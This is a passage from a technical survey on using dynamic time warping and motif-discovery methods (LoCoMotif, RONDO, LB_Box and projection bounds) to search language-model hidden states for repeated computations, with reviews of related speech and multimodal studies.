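Each path links two segments. To form groups, LoCoMotif takes each candidate segment within a chosen range of lengths and finds all the paths that cover it. Each of these paths leads to one matching segment, and the matching segments form a candidate set. The set includes the candidate itself, because the main diagonal is a path that matches every segment to itself.

LoCoMotif compares each member of a motif set only with the candidate. One member may be about half as long as the candidate and another about twice as long, so their tempos could differ by a factor of nearly 4, even though each path allows a factor of at most 2. As with any motif set under warping, a researcher would still have to compare the members with one another directly.

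The quality of a set is the harmonic mean of its similarity score *s* and its coverage *c*:

$$\varphi = \frac{2sc}{s+c}.$$

The similarity score *s* is the total similarity along the paths, excluding the candidate's match to itself, divided by the number of positions on all the paths. The coverage *c* is the share of the sequence that the other members occupy. Suppose the toy pair appears in a sequence of 20 tokens, and the path spans seven tokens of the longer occurrence. With the shorter occurrence as the candidate, *s* is 4/8, *c* is 7/20, and the quality is 0.41. A third occurrence of four tokens that matches perfectly would raise *s* to 8/12, *c* to 11/20, and the quality to 0.60.

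In long sequences, the ranking depends almost entirely on coverage. Ten nine-token occurrences in a sequence of 100,000 tokens have a coverage of 0.00081, and raising their similarity score from 0.5 to 0.9 would improve the quality by less than 0.1%. On language model activations, the ranking would favour whatever pattern covers the most tokens, perhaps list formatting or a repeated instruction. Only the strictness setting would ensure that the matches are close.

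LoCoMotif keeps the best set of segments, excludes others that overlap it too much, and searches again. It also rejects any set whose members overlap too much, which in repetitive data makes each motif contain one cycle instead of several. This could help with the earlier family stories, because the search could return seven single steps as one set instead of having to match two steps with five.

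### Tests on labelled recordings

Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues built test recordings by joining labelled examples, such as spoken digits, end to end. They separated the repeating digits with digits that occur only once, so if A and B repeat, a recording might be ACBDAEB. Otherwise the sequence AB could repeat and become a valid motif of its own.

Their metric counts an occurrence as found if it and the true segment overlap for more than half of the span they cover together. It then pairs the discovered sets with the true sets so that as many occurrences as possible match, and calculates an F1 score. The score falls if a method misses occurrences, reports false ones, or puts real ones in the wrong set.

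The table gives the percentage of test recordings on which LoCoMotif had a higher F1 score than each rival. The first column of results covers 600 recordings whose motifs vary in length. The other columns cover 2,200 recordings whose motifs have a single length, given to the methods either approximately or exactly.

| Rival | Lengths vary | Known within 50% | Known within 25% | Known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
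| Motiflets | 87% | 68% | 78% | 82% |
| VALMOD | 85% | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| SetFinder | – | – | – | 67% |
| LatentMotifs | – | – | – | 85% |

These results support LoCoMotif as a whole more than they support warping. The varying-length recordings all had several dimensions, but the competing methods could use only one, so part of LoCoMotif's advantage probably came from the additional data. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues also chose whether to use warping for each dataset, based on a separate set of recordings. They used it for handwriting and spoken digits but not for Japanese vowels. When the exact length was known, they used it for only two of eleven datasets, cricket signals and heartbeats.

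A test on physiotherapy exercises isolates the effect of warping better. Each of 40 recordings contained ten correct repetitions of an exercise, ten that were too fast, and ten with too little movement. LoCoMotif had to find all thirty and separate the three types. Its average F1 score was 0.88 with warping and 0.75 without, each at its best strictness setting. Warping helped even though speed was one of the differences between the groups. At strictness settings of 0.5 or below, LoCoMotif mixed the types together, and at 0.9 it found none of them. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues also made the search easier by letting candidates start and end only when the subject was near a resting position.

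A recording of 5,500 samples took about ten seconds to process. Processing time grows with the square of the length, so 100,000 tokens would take nearly an hour with the same range of motif lengths, and the similarity matrix would have ten billion entries.

In an independent comparison, Guerrini and colleagues tested 11 algorithms on 569 labelled series from eight real-world datasets. Each series had only one number per position, so a ranking based on them may not hold for activations, which have a vector at each position.

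### Constraints on what counts as a motif

In *Steering the LoCoMotif*, Yurtman, Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues (2025) repeated the physiotherapy test without the restriction to resting positions and got much worse results. LoCoMotif tended to find shifted motifs that contained the end of one repetition and the start of the next.

Their extended version, LoCoMotif-DoK, lets a user specify what the motifs should be like. Hard constraints rule out segments or sets, while soft constraints multiply a set's quality by a number between 0 and 1. In the physiotherapy test, they expected ten repetitions of each type, so a set of eight kept 80% of its quality, and each repetition beyond ten halved it. They also gave each type its own range of durations. At the best strictness settings, these additions improved the results greatly in one version of the test and slightly in the other.

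Yurtman and colleagues then tested constraints one at a time on labelled recordings:

- Requiring motifs to start and end near the true boundaries raised most F1 scores to 1, but this gives away much of the answer.
- A maximum number of occurrences helped, as did a minimum gap between them.
- Marking one region that had to contain an occurrence also helped.
- Requiring the exact number of occurrences usually didn't help, because one noisy occurrence could rule out the entire set. A preference for that number worked much better.
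- Limits on length made the results worse as a hard constraint and did not improve them as a soft one. A possible reason is that warping produces members of different lengths, some of which fall outside the limits.

For a language model, a researcher could require motifs to start at the beginning of a word and stay within one prompt. They could also require the set to include a passage where earlier experiments had located the computation of interest. These uses are conjectures, but the result on length suggests caution in limiting the number of tokens.

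### Grouping units instead of aligning positions

A warping path can skip a single extra token, but a missing step or a long repetition may break it. *RONDO* (Shi, Chandra and Plötz, 2026) avoids warping paths by first learning short units and then grouping sequences of units into motifs.

The RONDO method cuts a recording into short overlapping windows. A neural network encodes each window, and a clustering algorithm assigns it to a unit without needing the number of units in advance. RONDO then smooths the assignments to remove isolated switches. A small transformer summarizes every run of two to ten units as one vector, and RONDO clusters these vectors into motifs.

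During training, RONDO makes two damaged copies of each run by hiding units with a probability of 15% and dropping them with a probability of 10%. The transformer learns to give both copies similar vectors, so a run with a missing unit can end up in the same motif as the complete run without a step that aligns them.

This might not handle large differences in tempo. If a slow occurrence has the units AABBCCDD and a fast one has ABCD, turning the slow one into the fast one means dropping four of its eight units. Training drops each unit with a probability of 10%, so it drops four or more in only about one in 200 runs of eight units. RONDO also clusters runs of each length separately, and Shi and colleagues don't clearly explain how clusters from different lengths become one motif. A researcher could merge neighbouring copies of the same unit, which would turn AABBCCDD into ABCD. But if one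 unit corresponds to one relation in a family story, merging would also erase the difference between two relations and five.

Shi and colleagues tested RONDO on 267 recordings of human movement from six datasets. It had the highest recall on all six and assigned the largest share of time to the correct activity on five. Several discovered groups could count as the same activity, so these two measures don't penalize splitting an activity into pieces. Results for whole segments were mixed. On recordings of everyday physical activities, RONDO produced about 15 segments for every true one, and its F1 score was 23%, compared with 50% for the best competing method.

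Shi and colleagues also removed the second stage, leaving only the units. This lowered the share of correctly assigned time by 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points on three datasets, and by 12.5 points on recordings of people inside a car. On most of this data, then, the units alone gave most of the accuracy. Shi and colleagues did not compare RONDO with LoCoMotif. They also did not test repeated and missing units separately, so RONDO's tolerance for them is plausible given its training method, but unproven.

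Shi and colleagues learned units from one person's recordings and applied them to other people's. Keeping these units but relearning the motifs for each new recording raised the share of correctly assigned time from 62.2% to 63.5% on warehouse work and from 54.3% to 58.7% on the car recordings. If the same holds for activations, a researcher could compare sets of prompts by learning units once from a large body of text and then searching each set for new combinations of them.

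## Do these methods still work on vectors with thousands of dimensions?

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. In *TC-DTW*, Shen and Chi (2021) found no published applications of DTW to vectors with ten or more dimensions, because practitioners usually reduce the number of dimensions first. DTW is defined for any number of dimensions, but the lower bounds on the DTW distance loosen as the number grows, and a few coordinates can dominate the distance.

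### One envelope per dimension

LB_Keogh, the bound that measures how far a candidate leaves an envelope around the query, extends to vectors if every coordinate *p* gets its own envelope:

$$U_{j,p} = \max_{|i-j| \le r} q_{i,p}, \qquad L_{j,p} = \min_{|i-j| \le r} q_{i,p}.$$

The bound sums the squared excursions over all positions and coordinates. Bachmann and Freytag (2018), in *An Analytical Approach to Improving Time Warping on Multidimensional Time Series*, call it LB_Box because the envelopes at each position form a box around the query vectors inside the window. The candidate vector has to pair with at least one of those vectors, and none of them is closer to it than the box is.

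This bound can be much smaller than the true distance because the box also contains combinations of coordinates that never occurred together. Suppose the window holds the query vectors (0, 4), (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the candidate vector is (4, 4). Each coordinate of the candidate lies within its envelope, so the bound is 0, but the squared distance to the nearest query vector is 16.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the bound in this example from 0 to 8 but doesn't change shared-path DTW. The box changes because its sides always run parallel to the axes. Any rotation gives a valid bound, so a search can try several and use the largest. Shen and Chi cite earlier work showing that rotation can tighten the bound.

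LB_Box is the sum of the one-dimensional bounds, so it can't exceed the DTW distance computed with a separate path for each coordinate. That distance is 0 for the earlier pair of segments with two events in opposite orders, so LB_Box is also 0, even though the shared-path distance is 2. The bound can't detect differences in the order of events across coordinates.

Bachmann and Freytag prove that the expected tightness falls to a constant below 1 as the number of dimensions grows, and to zero if the segments and their windows also grow. The proof assumes that distances are independent and identically distributed, which is surely false for activations. But tightness also fell in their experiments on artificial data, in one case with only three dimensions. In Shen and Chi's tests on six datasets, the bound made searches 6.55 times as fast on average with three dimensions and 3.48 times as fast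 with ten.

Pruning gets harder even if the lower bound stays equally tight, because distances between high-dimensional vectors tend to be more alike. If the bound is always 80% of the true distance, a search can reject only candidates at least 1.25 times as far away as the best match so far. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measured distances between final-layer vectors for different passages from books. In Pythia, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20.

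### Projecting onto fewer directions

Another bound comes from running DTW on shorter vectors. Let *V* be a *d*-by-*k* matrix whose columns are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Adding further columns *W* completes a rotated set of axes. Rotation preserves length, so

$$\lVert x-y \rVert^2 = \lVert V^\top(x-y) \rVert^2 + \lVert W^\top(x-y) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert V^\top(x-y) \rVert^2.$$

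Every local cost in the warping table therefore falls or stays the same when we keep only the *k* coordinates along *V*. Now take the cheapest path in the full table. The same path is allowed in the projected table and costs no more there, and the cheapest projected path costs no more than that one. Hence

$$\mathrm{DTW}_r(XV,\,YV) \;\le\; \mathrm{DTW}_r(X,\,Y).$$

The proof needs the same window on both sides, and it fails if we rescale the projected coordinates, e.g. to give them equal variance. For the cosine cost, we can rescale each activation to length 1 before projecting, but not again afterwards.

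Any orthonormal directions give a valid bound, but some give a much tighter one. In the example with two events in opposite orders, projecting onto the first coordinate gives a distance of 0. The direction along which the vectors vary most runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and projecting onto it gives a distance of 1, half the true distance.

Principal components are the orthonormal directions that capture the most variance. Averaged over random pairs of tokens, the share of squared distance that a projection preserves equals the share of variance that its directions explain, so no other *k* directions preserve more squared distance on average than the first *k* principal components. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) rescaled residual stream vectors from six models to length 1 and found that 30 components explained 40% to 90% of the variance.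 Taking square roots gives a typical projected distance of about 63% to 95% of the true distance.

These figures pool all layers on one kind of prompt, so a single layer could look different. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured ten million vectors from one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the residual stream's effective rank, a measure of how many directions the data spreads across, was about 90% of its dimensions. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a few directions can hold much of the variance while thousands of others hold a little each. But close matches may differ mainly in the low-variance directions, which would make the bound loosest for the pairs a motif search has to rank.

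### Computing all the distances at once

DTW uses the vectors only to fill in the local costs. We can write each cost as

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = \lVert x_i \rVert^2 + \lVert x_j \rVert^2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x_j,$$

so one matrix multiplication, $XX^\top$, provides everything needed for every pair of tokens. After that, the path calculation reads one number per cell, and its cost no longer depends on the dimension.

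For 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, the 200,000 × 200,000 matrix has 4 × 10¹⁰ cells. Each cell needs about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, so the whole matrix needs about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations. A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about three seconds. Storing the matrix at four bytes per cell would take 160 gigabytes, so a program would work through it one block of prompts at a time.

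The table compares this with the computation needed to run DTW on every pair of 20-token segments with a warping window of 4. There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ such pairs, and each has 160 cells inside the band.

| Step | Cells | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All token distances, 4,096 dimensions | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Same, computing each pair once | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Same, with 30 principal components | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹² |
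| DTW on every pair of segments | 2.6 × 10¹² | about 10¹³ |

DTW takes fewer operations than the matrix multiplication here, but it could still take longer, because each cell can be computed only after the neighbours it depends on, and graphics processors are much better at multiplying matrices than at sequential work like this.

When the distances are already available, LB_Box wastes time on raw activations. It needs up to 163,840 comparisons per pair of segments, whereas filling in DTW's 160 cells takes around 500 operations. A better bound takes the smallest actual distance from each token to any token inside the window (16 instead of 0 in the box example) and adds these up. Shen and Chi describe this bound but reject it for general use because computing the distances takes about as long as DTW. They approximate it with several smaller boxes, or with the triangle inequality, which holds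 between individual vectors even though DTW doesn't satisfy it.

Once the matrix *D* of squared distances exists, the tighter bound becomes very cheap. For two segments whose starts are *δ* tokens apart, let

$$M_\delta[i] = \min_{|e| \le r} D[i,\, i+\delta+e].$$

Every warping path must pair token *i* with one of these tokens, so the sum of $M_\delta[i]$ over the first segment's tokens is a lower bound. The search can update this sum from one pair of segments to the next with the shortcut that makes Euclidean motif search fast, so the work per pair doesn't depend on segment length. This only works if the search doesn't normalize each segment separately.

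Projection helps when the matrix multiplication is the bottleneck. A search can compute distances in 30 dimensions, discard most pairs, and compare the rest in all 4,096 dimensions. Each remaining pair then takes about 1.3 million operations, so the search saves work only if fewer than about 0.8% of pairs remain, or somewhat more if those pairs overlap and share cells. Bounds also matter more for longer segments and wider windows, where each DTW table has more cells.

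Computing distances from $XX^\top$ can cause rounding errors. A single coordinate of 10,000 makes the squared norm at least 10⁸, and single-precision numbers of that size are 8 apart, so subtracting them to get a squared distance loses smaller differences. Subtracting the mean activation from every vector first reduces the problem without changing any distance.

### Similarities that round to zero

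LoCoMotif has a different problem, because its similarity $\exp(-\lVert x-y \rVert^2)$ shrinks quickly as distances grow. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues give each coordinate a variance of 1, so two unrelated tokens have an expected squared distance of 2*d*, or 8,192 when *d* = 4,096. At that distance, the similarity is about 10⁻³⁵⁵⁸. The computer stores this as zero, because the smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

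Similarities that round to zero could make the method fail without any error message. The default threshold is the 80th percentile of the similarities. If at least 80% of them have rounded to zero, the threshold is also zero, and every pair of tokens counts as similar. The penalty for mismatches then never applies, so paths continue through unrelated text.

Dividing the squared distance by *d* fixes the rounding and gives unrelated tokens a similarity of about e⁻², or 0.14. Dividing by the median squared distance also works and adapts to the data. Both methods keep the similarities in the same order, so the same cells should pass the threshold as in an exact calculation. But the scale determines how much more a close match adds to the running total than a mediocre one, so researchers should report the scale and check that the motifs still appear at other scales.

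### Outlier coordinates and first tokens

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found coordinates in 20 of 24 models that were above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median size within the same token's vector. In Qwen2.5 7B, one coordinate reached 13,248 in a vector with a median of 5. Its square is about 176 million, while the squares of 4,096 coordinates of size 5 would sum to about 100,000.

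These massive activations occur mostly at particular tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried each vocabulary item as the first token in seven models, and over 98% of the items produced a massive activation. Periods and newlines can also produce them. The activations arise in an early layer and disappear near the end of the network. Between those layers, the affected tokens' vectors point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1 in Llama 2 7B.

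On raw activations from a middle layer, the beginnings of unrelated prompts would therefore look alike. A segment containing an affected period would be close to other segments that contain one and extremely far from segments that don't, because DTW has to pair the period with some token in the other segment. The search could therefore group segments by their punctuation.

Principal components would not fix this by themselves. If one token in 200 has a coordinate of 13,248 and the others are near zero there, that coordinate's variance is about 870,000, nearly nine times the squared length of the ordinary vector above. The first component would point mostly along this coordinate. The lower bound would still be valid, but one of its few directions would carry no information about ordinary tokens.

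The first token of each prompt is easy to leave out. Removing periods from the middle of segments would change the segments' token counts and therefore the tempo ratio, so it seems better to keep the periods and drop only their affected coordinates. Sun and colleagues note that the remaining coordinates can still differ considerably between two such tokens. But the next block rescales the whole vector before using it, which makes those differences tiny, so a match in the remaining coordinates may not reflect anything the model uses at that point.

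Outliers aren't always so extreme. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average and at most 17% in any model. For these milder cases, *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) tested three corrections: standardizing each dimension, removing the few strongest directions, and comparing ranks instead of values. Correcting for the dominant dimensions brought similarities between vectors closer to human judgments of word similarity.

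### Irrelevant dimensions

Irrelevant dimensions can hide a pattern even if none of them is large. In *Matrix Profile VI*, Yeh, Kavantzas and Keogh placed a motif in two dimensions and added random walks as extra dimensions. The search still found the motif with one extra dimension, but did no better than chance with eight. In a 38-dimensional recording of a boxer, the closest pair across all dimensions was an uppercut and a dodge, while a search using the best three dimensions matched two occurrences of the same punch.

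For every pair of segments, the mSTAMP algorithm computes a separate distance for each dimension, sorts these distances, and averages the *k* smallest. One sort is enough for every value of *k*. To choose *k*, the user can look for the point where the motif distance jumps, or let the program pick the value that compresses the matching segments best. The compression rule almost always found a motif that spanned four dimensions, even among 256 irrelevant ones.

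This would be hard to apply to activations. The algorithm compares segments position by position, without warping. Under DTW with a shared path, the best dimensions depend on the path and the best path depends on the dimensions, so sorting no longer solves the problem. With 4,096 dimensions to choose from, some will also match by chance. Selecting coordinates helps only if the pattern occupies a few of them, but a model may represent it along a direction that involves thousands.

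### Which vectors to search

Raw activations keep everything, including information irrelevant to the computation of interest. Principal components are a good filter for them, but defining similarity by those components assumes that high variance means relevance. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, because the tens of dimensions that were enough to predict brain recordings from a model's activations weren't the directions of greatest variance.

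Researchers can instead choose directions by what they do in the model. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) learns orthonormal directions for a task. It chooses them so that removing all other variation from every token's activation changes the model's output as little as possible. A DTW distance in that subspace ignores differences that hardly affect the task. It is also a lower bound on the distance in the full space, though possibly a loose one. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) separates information about meaning from information about the tokens themselves in Llama 2 7B, and could reduce its transformations to 256 dimensions without hurting performance. The information about meaning might help a search find more than repeated wording.

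A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If its features correspond to recognizable concepts, choosing dimensions would make more sense than it does with raw coordinates, because a researcher could keep the features related to, e.g., family relations and discard those for formatting. But distances between feature values can exceed distances between activations, so they aren't lower bounds, because the dictionary's directions aren't orthonormal. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each of two tokens activates a different one with strength 1. The squared distance is 2 between the feature values but only 0.2 between the activations they represent. The features also omit any part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

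Mean-centred activations with the outliers removed seem the safest input for a first search, with principal components as a filter. A second search on task directions or autoencoder features could then test whether the same segments still match. This order is a judgment based on the mathematics, since none of these studies compares the inputs in a warped motif search.

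## What has warping shown on the hidden states of real networks?

Speech researchers use DTW to find repeated words in untranscribed recordings. This resembles searching for computations that repeat at different speeds, because people rarely say a word twice at exactly the same speed. Language model researchers have used warping more narrowly, to align two sequences they already know correspond.

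### Repeated words in untranscribed speech

Ordinary DTW can't pick out a word that two longer utterances share, because it aligns the utterances from beginning to end. *Unsupervised neural and Bayesian models for zero-resource speech processing* (2017) describes Park and Glass's segmental DTW, which looks for similar stretches inside the utterances instead. It represents each recording as a sequence of vectors, one per short frame of sound, and divides the warping table for two utterances into diagonal bands. Each band starts at a different offset, so a word near the start of one utterance can match the same word near the end of the other. In each band, DTW finds the path with the smallest total distance between matched frames, then trims it to the section with the lowest average distance that meets a minimum length.

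Suppose the costs along one path are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.46, which looks like a poor match. With a minimum length of four pairs, trimming keeps the middle four, whose average is 0.1. Without a minimum length, it would keep only the pair with a cost of 0. A spoken word usually lasts for dozens of frames, so the minimum can be fairly long without losing many words. With a five-token phrase, there is much less room between a minimum so short that it admits accidental matches and one so long that it excludes the phrase.

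The trimmed matches are pairs, which are then grouped. Park and Glass treated similar segments as linked points in a graph and looked for clusters, each of which should correspond to one word or phrase, according to *Unsupervised Pattern Discovery from Thematic Speech Archives Based on Multilingual Bottleneck Features* (2020). *A segmental framework for fully-unsupervised large-vocabulary speech recognition* (2016) reports that work after Park and Glass kept this design and mostly improved the features or the speed.

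Speech research also has a standard way to score discovered patterns, which motif search on activations lacks. Normalized edit distance (NED) measures how closely the two segments in a pair match. It is the number of changes needed to turn one segment's sequence of speech sounds into the other's, divided by the length of the longer sequence. "Cat" and "cap" differ in one sound out of three, so their NED is 0.33. A system's score is the average NED over all the pairs it discovers, and lower is better. Coverage is the share of the speech that the discovered patterns include.

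A high average NED means that many matches join segments that sound different. It isn't a direct count of how often a system merges different words, because "two" and "too" have a NED of 0, and a pair of unrelated words raises the average more than a pair that differs in one sound.

Systems usually improve either NED or coverage at the expense of the other. *Self-Expressing Autoencoders for Unsupervised Spoken Term Discovery* (2020) reports that a baseline built on segmental DTW discarded so many segments that it covered only about 4% of the speech. Its NED was therefore better than that of a system that labelled all of the speech, because NED counts only the pairs a system reports. In *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2020* (2020), two systems that used a probabilistic version of DTW, one favouring coverage and the other purity, clearly improved on the earlier trade-off.

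More recent systems take their features from self-supervised networks, which learn from untranscribed audio. These features are the closest counterpart in speech to a language model's activations. *Spoken-Term Discovery using Discrete Speech Units* (2024) reports that its system's NED is 13.5 points lower on average than that of probabilistic DTW at comparable coverage. But the DTW systems used spectral features, which describe the sound itself, while the new system used features from networks trained on large datasets. The improvement could come from the features, the matching method, or both, so it doesn't show that warping works badly on network features.

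*Speech Sequence Embeddings using Nearest Neighbors Contrastive Learning* (2022) also starts from network features, taken from layer 8 of the speech model wav2vec 2.0, but it converts each stretch of speech into a single vector. The trade-off between NED and coverage remains. Settle (2023), in *Neural Approaches to Spoken Content Embeddings*, explains why single vectors might replace DTW. DTW needs no labelled examples, but its accuracy is limited and each comparison is slow. A network can learn to give two recordings of the same word similar vectors, whatever their lengths, and comparing the vectors takes one dot product.

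The simplest such vector is the average over the segment, which loses the order of events. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the two segments contain the same two events in opposite orders, so their averages are equal even though their shared-path DTW distance is 2. A learned vector can preserve order, but only if its training rewards doing so. Training it to recognize repeated computations would require examples of them, which the search is supposed to find.

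A researcher could adapt the two scores to activations by building prompts with known steps. Each segment would have a sequence of labels such as "find the antonym, capitalize", and the edit distance between two label sequences would replace the distance between speech sounds. This suggestion depends on the labels describing what the model actually does.

### Speech and text in the same model

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies DTW to the hidden states of four language models that accept both speech and text: Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. The researchers gave each model the same questions in both forms, drawn from SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of a multiple-choice exam, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. All four models answered less accurately from speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on BBH, for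 example, was 72.7% from text and 59.9% from speech. The researchers wanted to find where in the network the two versions of a question diverge.

A spoken question occupies many more positions than the same question in text, so comparing their hidden states requires pairing their positions. Hsu and colleagues did this by running DTW once per question, using the cosine similarity between speech and text states at one layer (layer 10 for SpeechMMLU and layer 20 for BBH). They reused the path for every pair of layers. When several speech positions matched the same text token, they averaged the states at those positions. Adding a warping window did not change the statistics they checked.

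They then measured similarity with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* hold the aligned speech and text vectors, with one row per position. CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle_F}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert HLH\rVert_F}, \qquad K = XX^\top,\quad L = YY^\top,$$

where *H* subtracts the means. *K* contains the dot product of every speech position with every other, and *L* does the same for text. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables after centering. It is high when the positions that resemble each other in speech also resemble each other in text, even if the speech vectors are far from the text vectors. A motif search would rank pairs by the distance between vectors, so a high CKA doesn't guarantee that the search would find the match.

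In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the similarity between speech and text was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones. The layers corresponded only loosely, and on SpeechMMLU each speech layer was about equally similar to roughly six text layers. LLaMA-Omni showed broad similarity with less correspondence between specific layers, and Qwen2-Audio had no clear band of high similarity in the middle layers.

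### What the permutation controls rule out

Raw CKA values can be misleadingly high when vectors have many more dimensions than there are positions. Unrelated random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so *K* and *L* are both close to a multiple of the identity matrix and CKA is close to 1. Shuffling the order of the text positions preserves this effect but breaks the correspondence with speech, so CKA after shuffling is a useful baseline.

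Hsu and colleagues ran this control on 100 questions per benchmark in the two models with a clear middle band. To make sure averaging hadn't created the similarity, they kept only one speech position for each text token. They compared the results with 20 shuffles of the text positions. The table shows how much two measures exceeded their shuffled values: the rise in CKA from the early to the middle layers, and the number of text layers within 5% of each speech layer's highest CKA. The last column comes from a separate control.

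| Model and benchmark | Extra rise in CKA | Extra layers in the band | Rise with right question minus wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SpeechMMLU | 0.095 | 7.6 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, BBH | 0.098 | 5.6 | 0.008 |
| MiniCPM-o, SpeechMMLU | 0.134 | 5.2 | 0.052 |
| MiniCPM-o, BBH | 0.092 | 5.5 | −0.003 |

All eight differences from the shuffled baseline have 95% intervals above zero. The separate control takes one vector from the end of each question and checks, without DTW, whether 100 spoken questions correspond better to their own texts than to the texts of other questions. Only Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU met all three criteria that Hsu and colleagues set, and for MiniCPM-o on BBH the spoken questions corresponded slightly better to the wrong texts.

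The shuffled baseline is also fairly easy to beat. DTW pairs positions whose vectors are similar at layer 10 or 20, and both layers are in the middle range where Hsu and colleagues then find high similarity. This selection could raise CKA in those layers even if the two inputs had little in common, and shuffling afterwards would remove the increase. A stricter control would run DTW between a spoken question and the text of a different question, then measure CKA along that path. Motif search needs this kind of control even more, because it reports the best match out of billions.

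Hsu and colleagues also compared what each layer adds to the residual stream. For every speech layer in Qwen2.5-Omni, the most similar addition came from the text layer with the same number. The average cosine similarity was 0.33 on SpeechMMLU and 0.30 on BBH, compared with 0.03 between different layers. This match is more specific than the broad band of similar states, and it is more direct evidence about whether the model processes speech and text in the same way. But the comparison used an alignment from the embedding layer, which was the least stable choice in their tests, and the result is still a correlation.

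### Similar middle layers, different answers

If the middle layers are similar for both versions of a question, we might expect the model to give the same answer to both. Hsu and colleagues tested this with the answer margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. They calculated it at the last position of the prompt by applying the model's output stage to each layer in turn. They didn't use DTW here because they needed only one position from each input.

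The test used 1,000 BBH questions with Qwen2.5-Omni, which answered 233 correctly only from text and 107 correctly only from speech. The text margin minus the speech margin, averaged over the last six layers (23 to 28), was +0.1351 for the questions answered correctly only from text and −0.2301 for those answered correctly only from speech. The two groups therefore differed by 0.3652, with a 95% interval from 0.2867 to 0.4426.

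The direction of this contrast isn't surprising, because the groups were defined by which input led to the correct answer. The more informative result is that the margins separate in the late layers, after the layers where speech and text look most alike. Hsu and colleagues conclude that aligned representations don't imply that the model uses them in the same way. But their evidence combines averages from different samples. The similarity controls used 100 BBH questions and the margins used the 340 on which speech and text disagreed, so we don't know how well aligned the middle layers were on those 340.

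Hsu and colleagues found some causal evidence that the late layers matter. They made the model's attention to the speech more concentrated in layers 23 to 28, without changing the input. This widened the gap between the scores of two possible answers in all four versions of the test, though only by 0.008 to 0.033. The gap widened regardless of which answer was correct, so this doesn't show that more concentrated attention would fix the errors.

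The number of positions can itself affect a model's answer. Playing the audio 1.2 times as fast corrected 61 of 178 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni had answered correctly from text but not from audio. Merging similar speech positions inside the network corrected 26. Under a different evaluation procedure, the figures were 113 and 99 out of 233, but merging also introduced enough new errors to lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points. Repeating each word of a text question also lowered accuracy. DTW adds little or no distance for repeated positions, but the model may respond to them.

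The main limitation of this study for motif search is that Hsu and colleagues knew which text matched each recording before running DTW. Each recording contained the same words as its text in the same order, which is why they considered a monotonic path reasonable. They needed DTW only to find which positions correspond. A motif search also has to find which two segments correspond, and DTW returns a path for any two segments, related or not. The study is therefore evidence that warping can align hidden states at very different tempos, but it did not measure how many false matches a search would return.

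### Latent steps and written reasoning

The same limitation applies to a study of models that do part of their reasoning without writing it out. In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to begin their reasoning with a fixed number of latent steps and then continue in ordinary text. In each latent step, the model feeds itself a continuous vector instead of a word's embedding. With ten latent steps, the 1.7-billion-parameter model typically needed about 350 steps in total to solve a problem from the MATH500 benchmark, while a model trained to write out all its reasoning needed about 2,000 tokens.

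Kumar and colleagues asked how far the latent steps had advanced through the reasoning that the other model wrote out. They ran the written reasoning through the latent model, so that both sequences of hidden states came from the same network. They then matched every latent state to a written token, keeping the order and making the total cosine cost as small as possible. As with DTW, a recurrence finds the best alignment. The lowest total for the first *k* latent states, with the last of them matched to token *j*, is

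$$\gamma(k,j) = c(k,j) + \min_{i \le j}\, \gamma(k-1,\,i),$$

where $c(k,j)$ is the cosine cost between latent state *k* and the state at token *j*, and $\gamma(0,i) = 0$. Unlike a DTW path, this alignment can skip any number of written tokens, and it doesn't have to begin at the first token or end at the last. This freedom is necessary for matching ten steps with a trace of perhaps a thousand tokens, a ratio that LoCoMotif's steps, with their maximum of 2, could never reach.

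Progress is the position of the last matched token divided by the length of the trace. Average progress was higher when the model went on to answer correctly:

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| MATH500 (harder problems) | 81.0% | 70.9% |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 89.2% | 85.2% |

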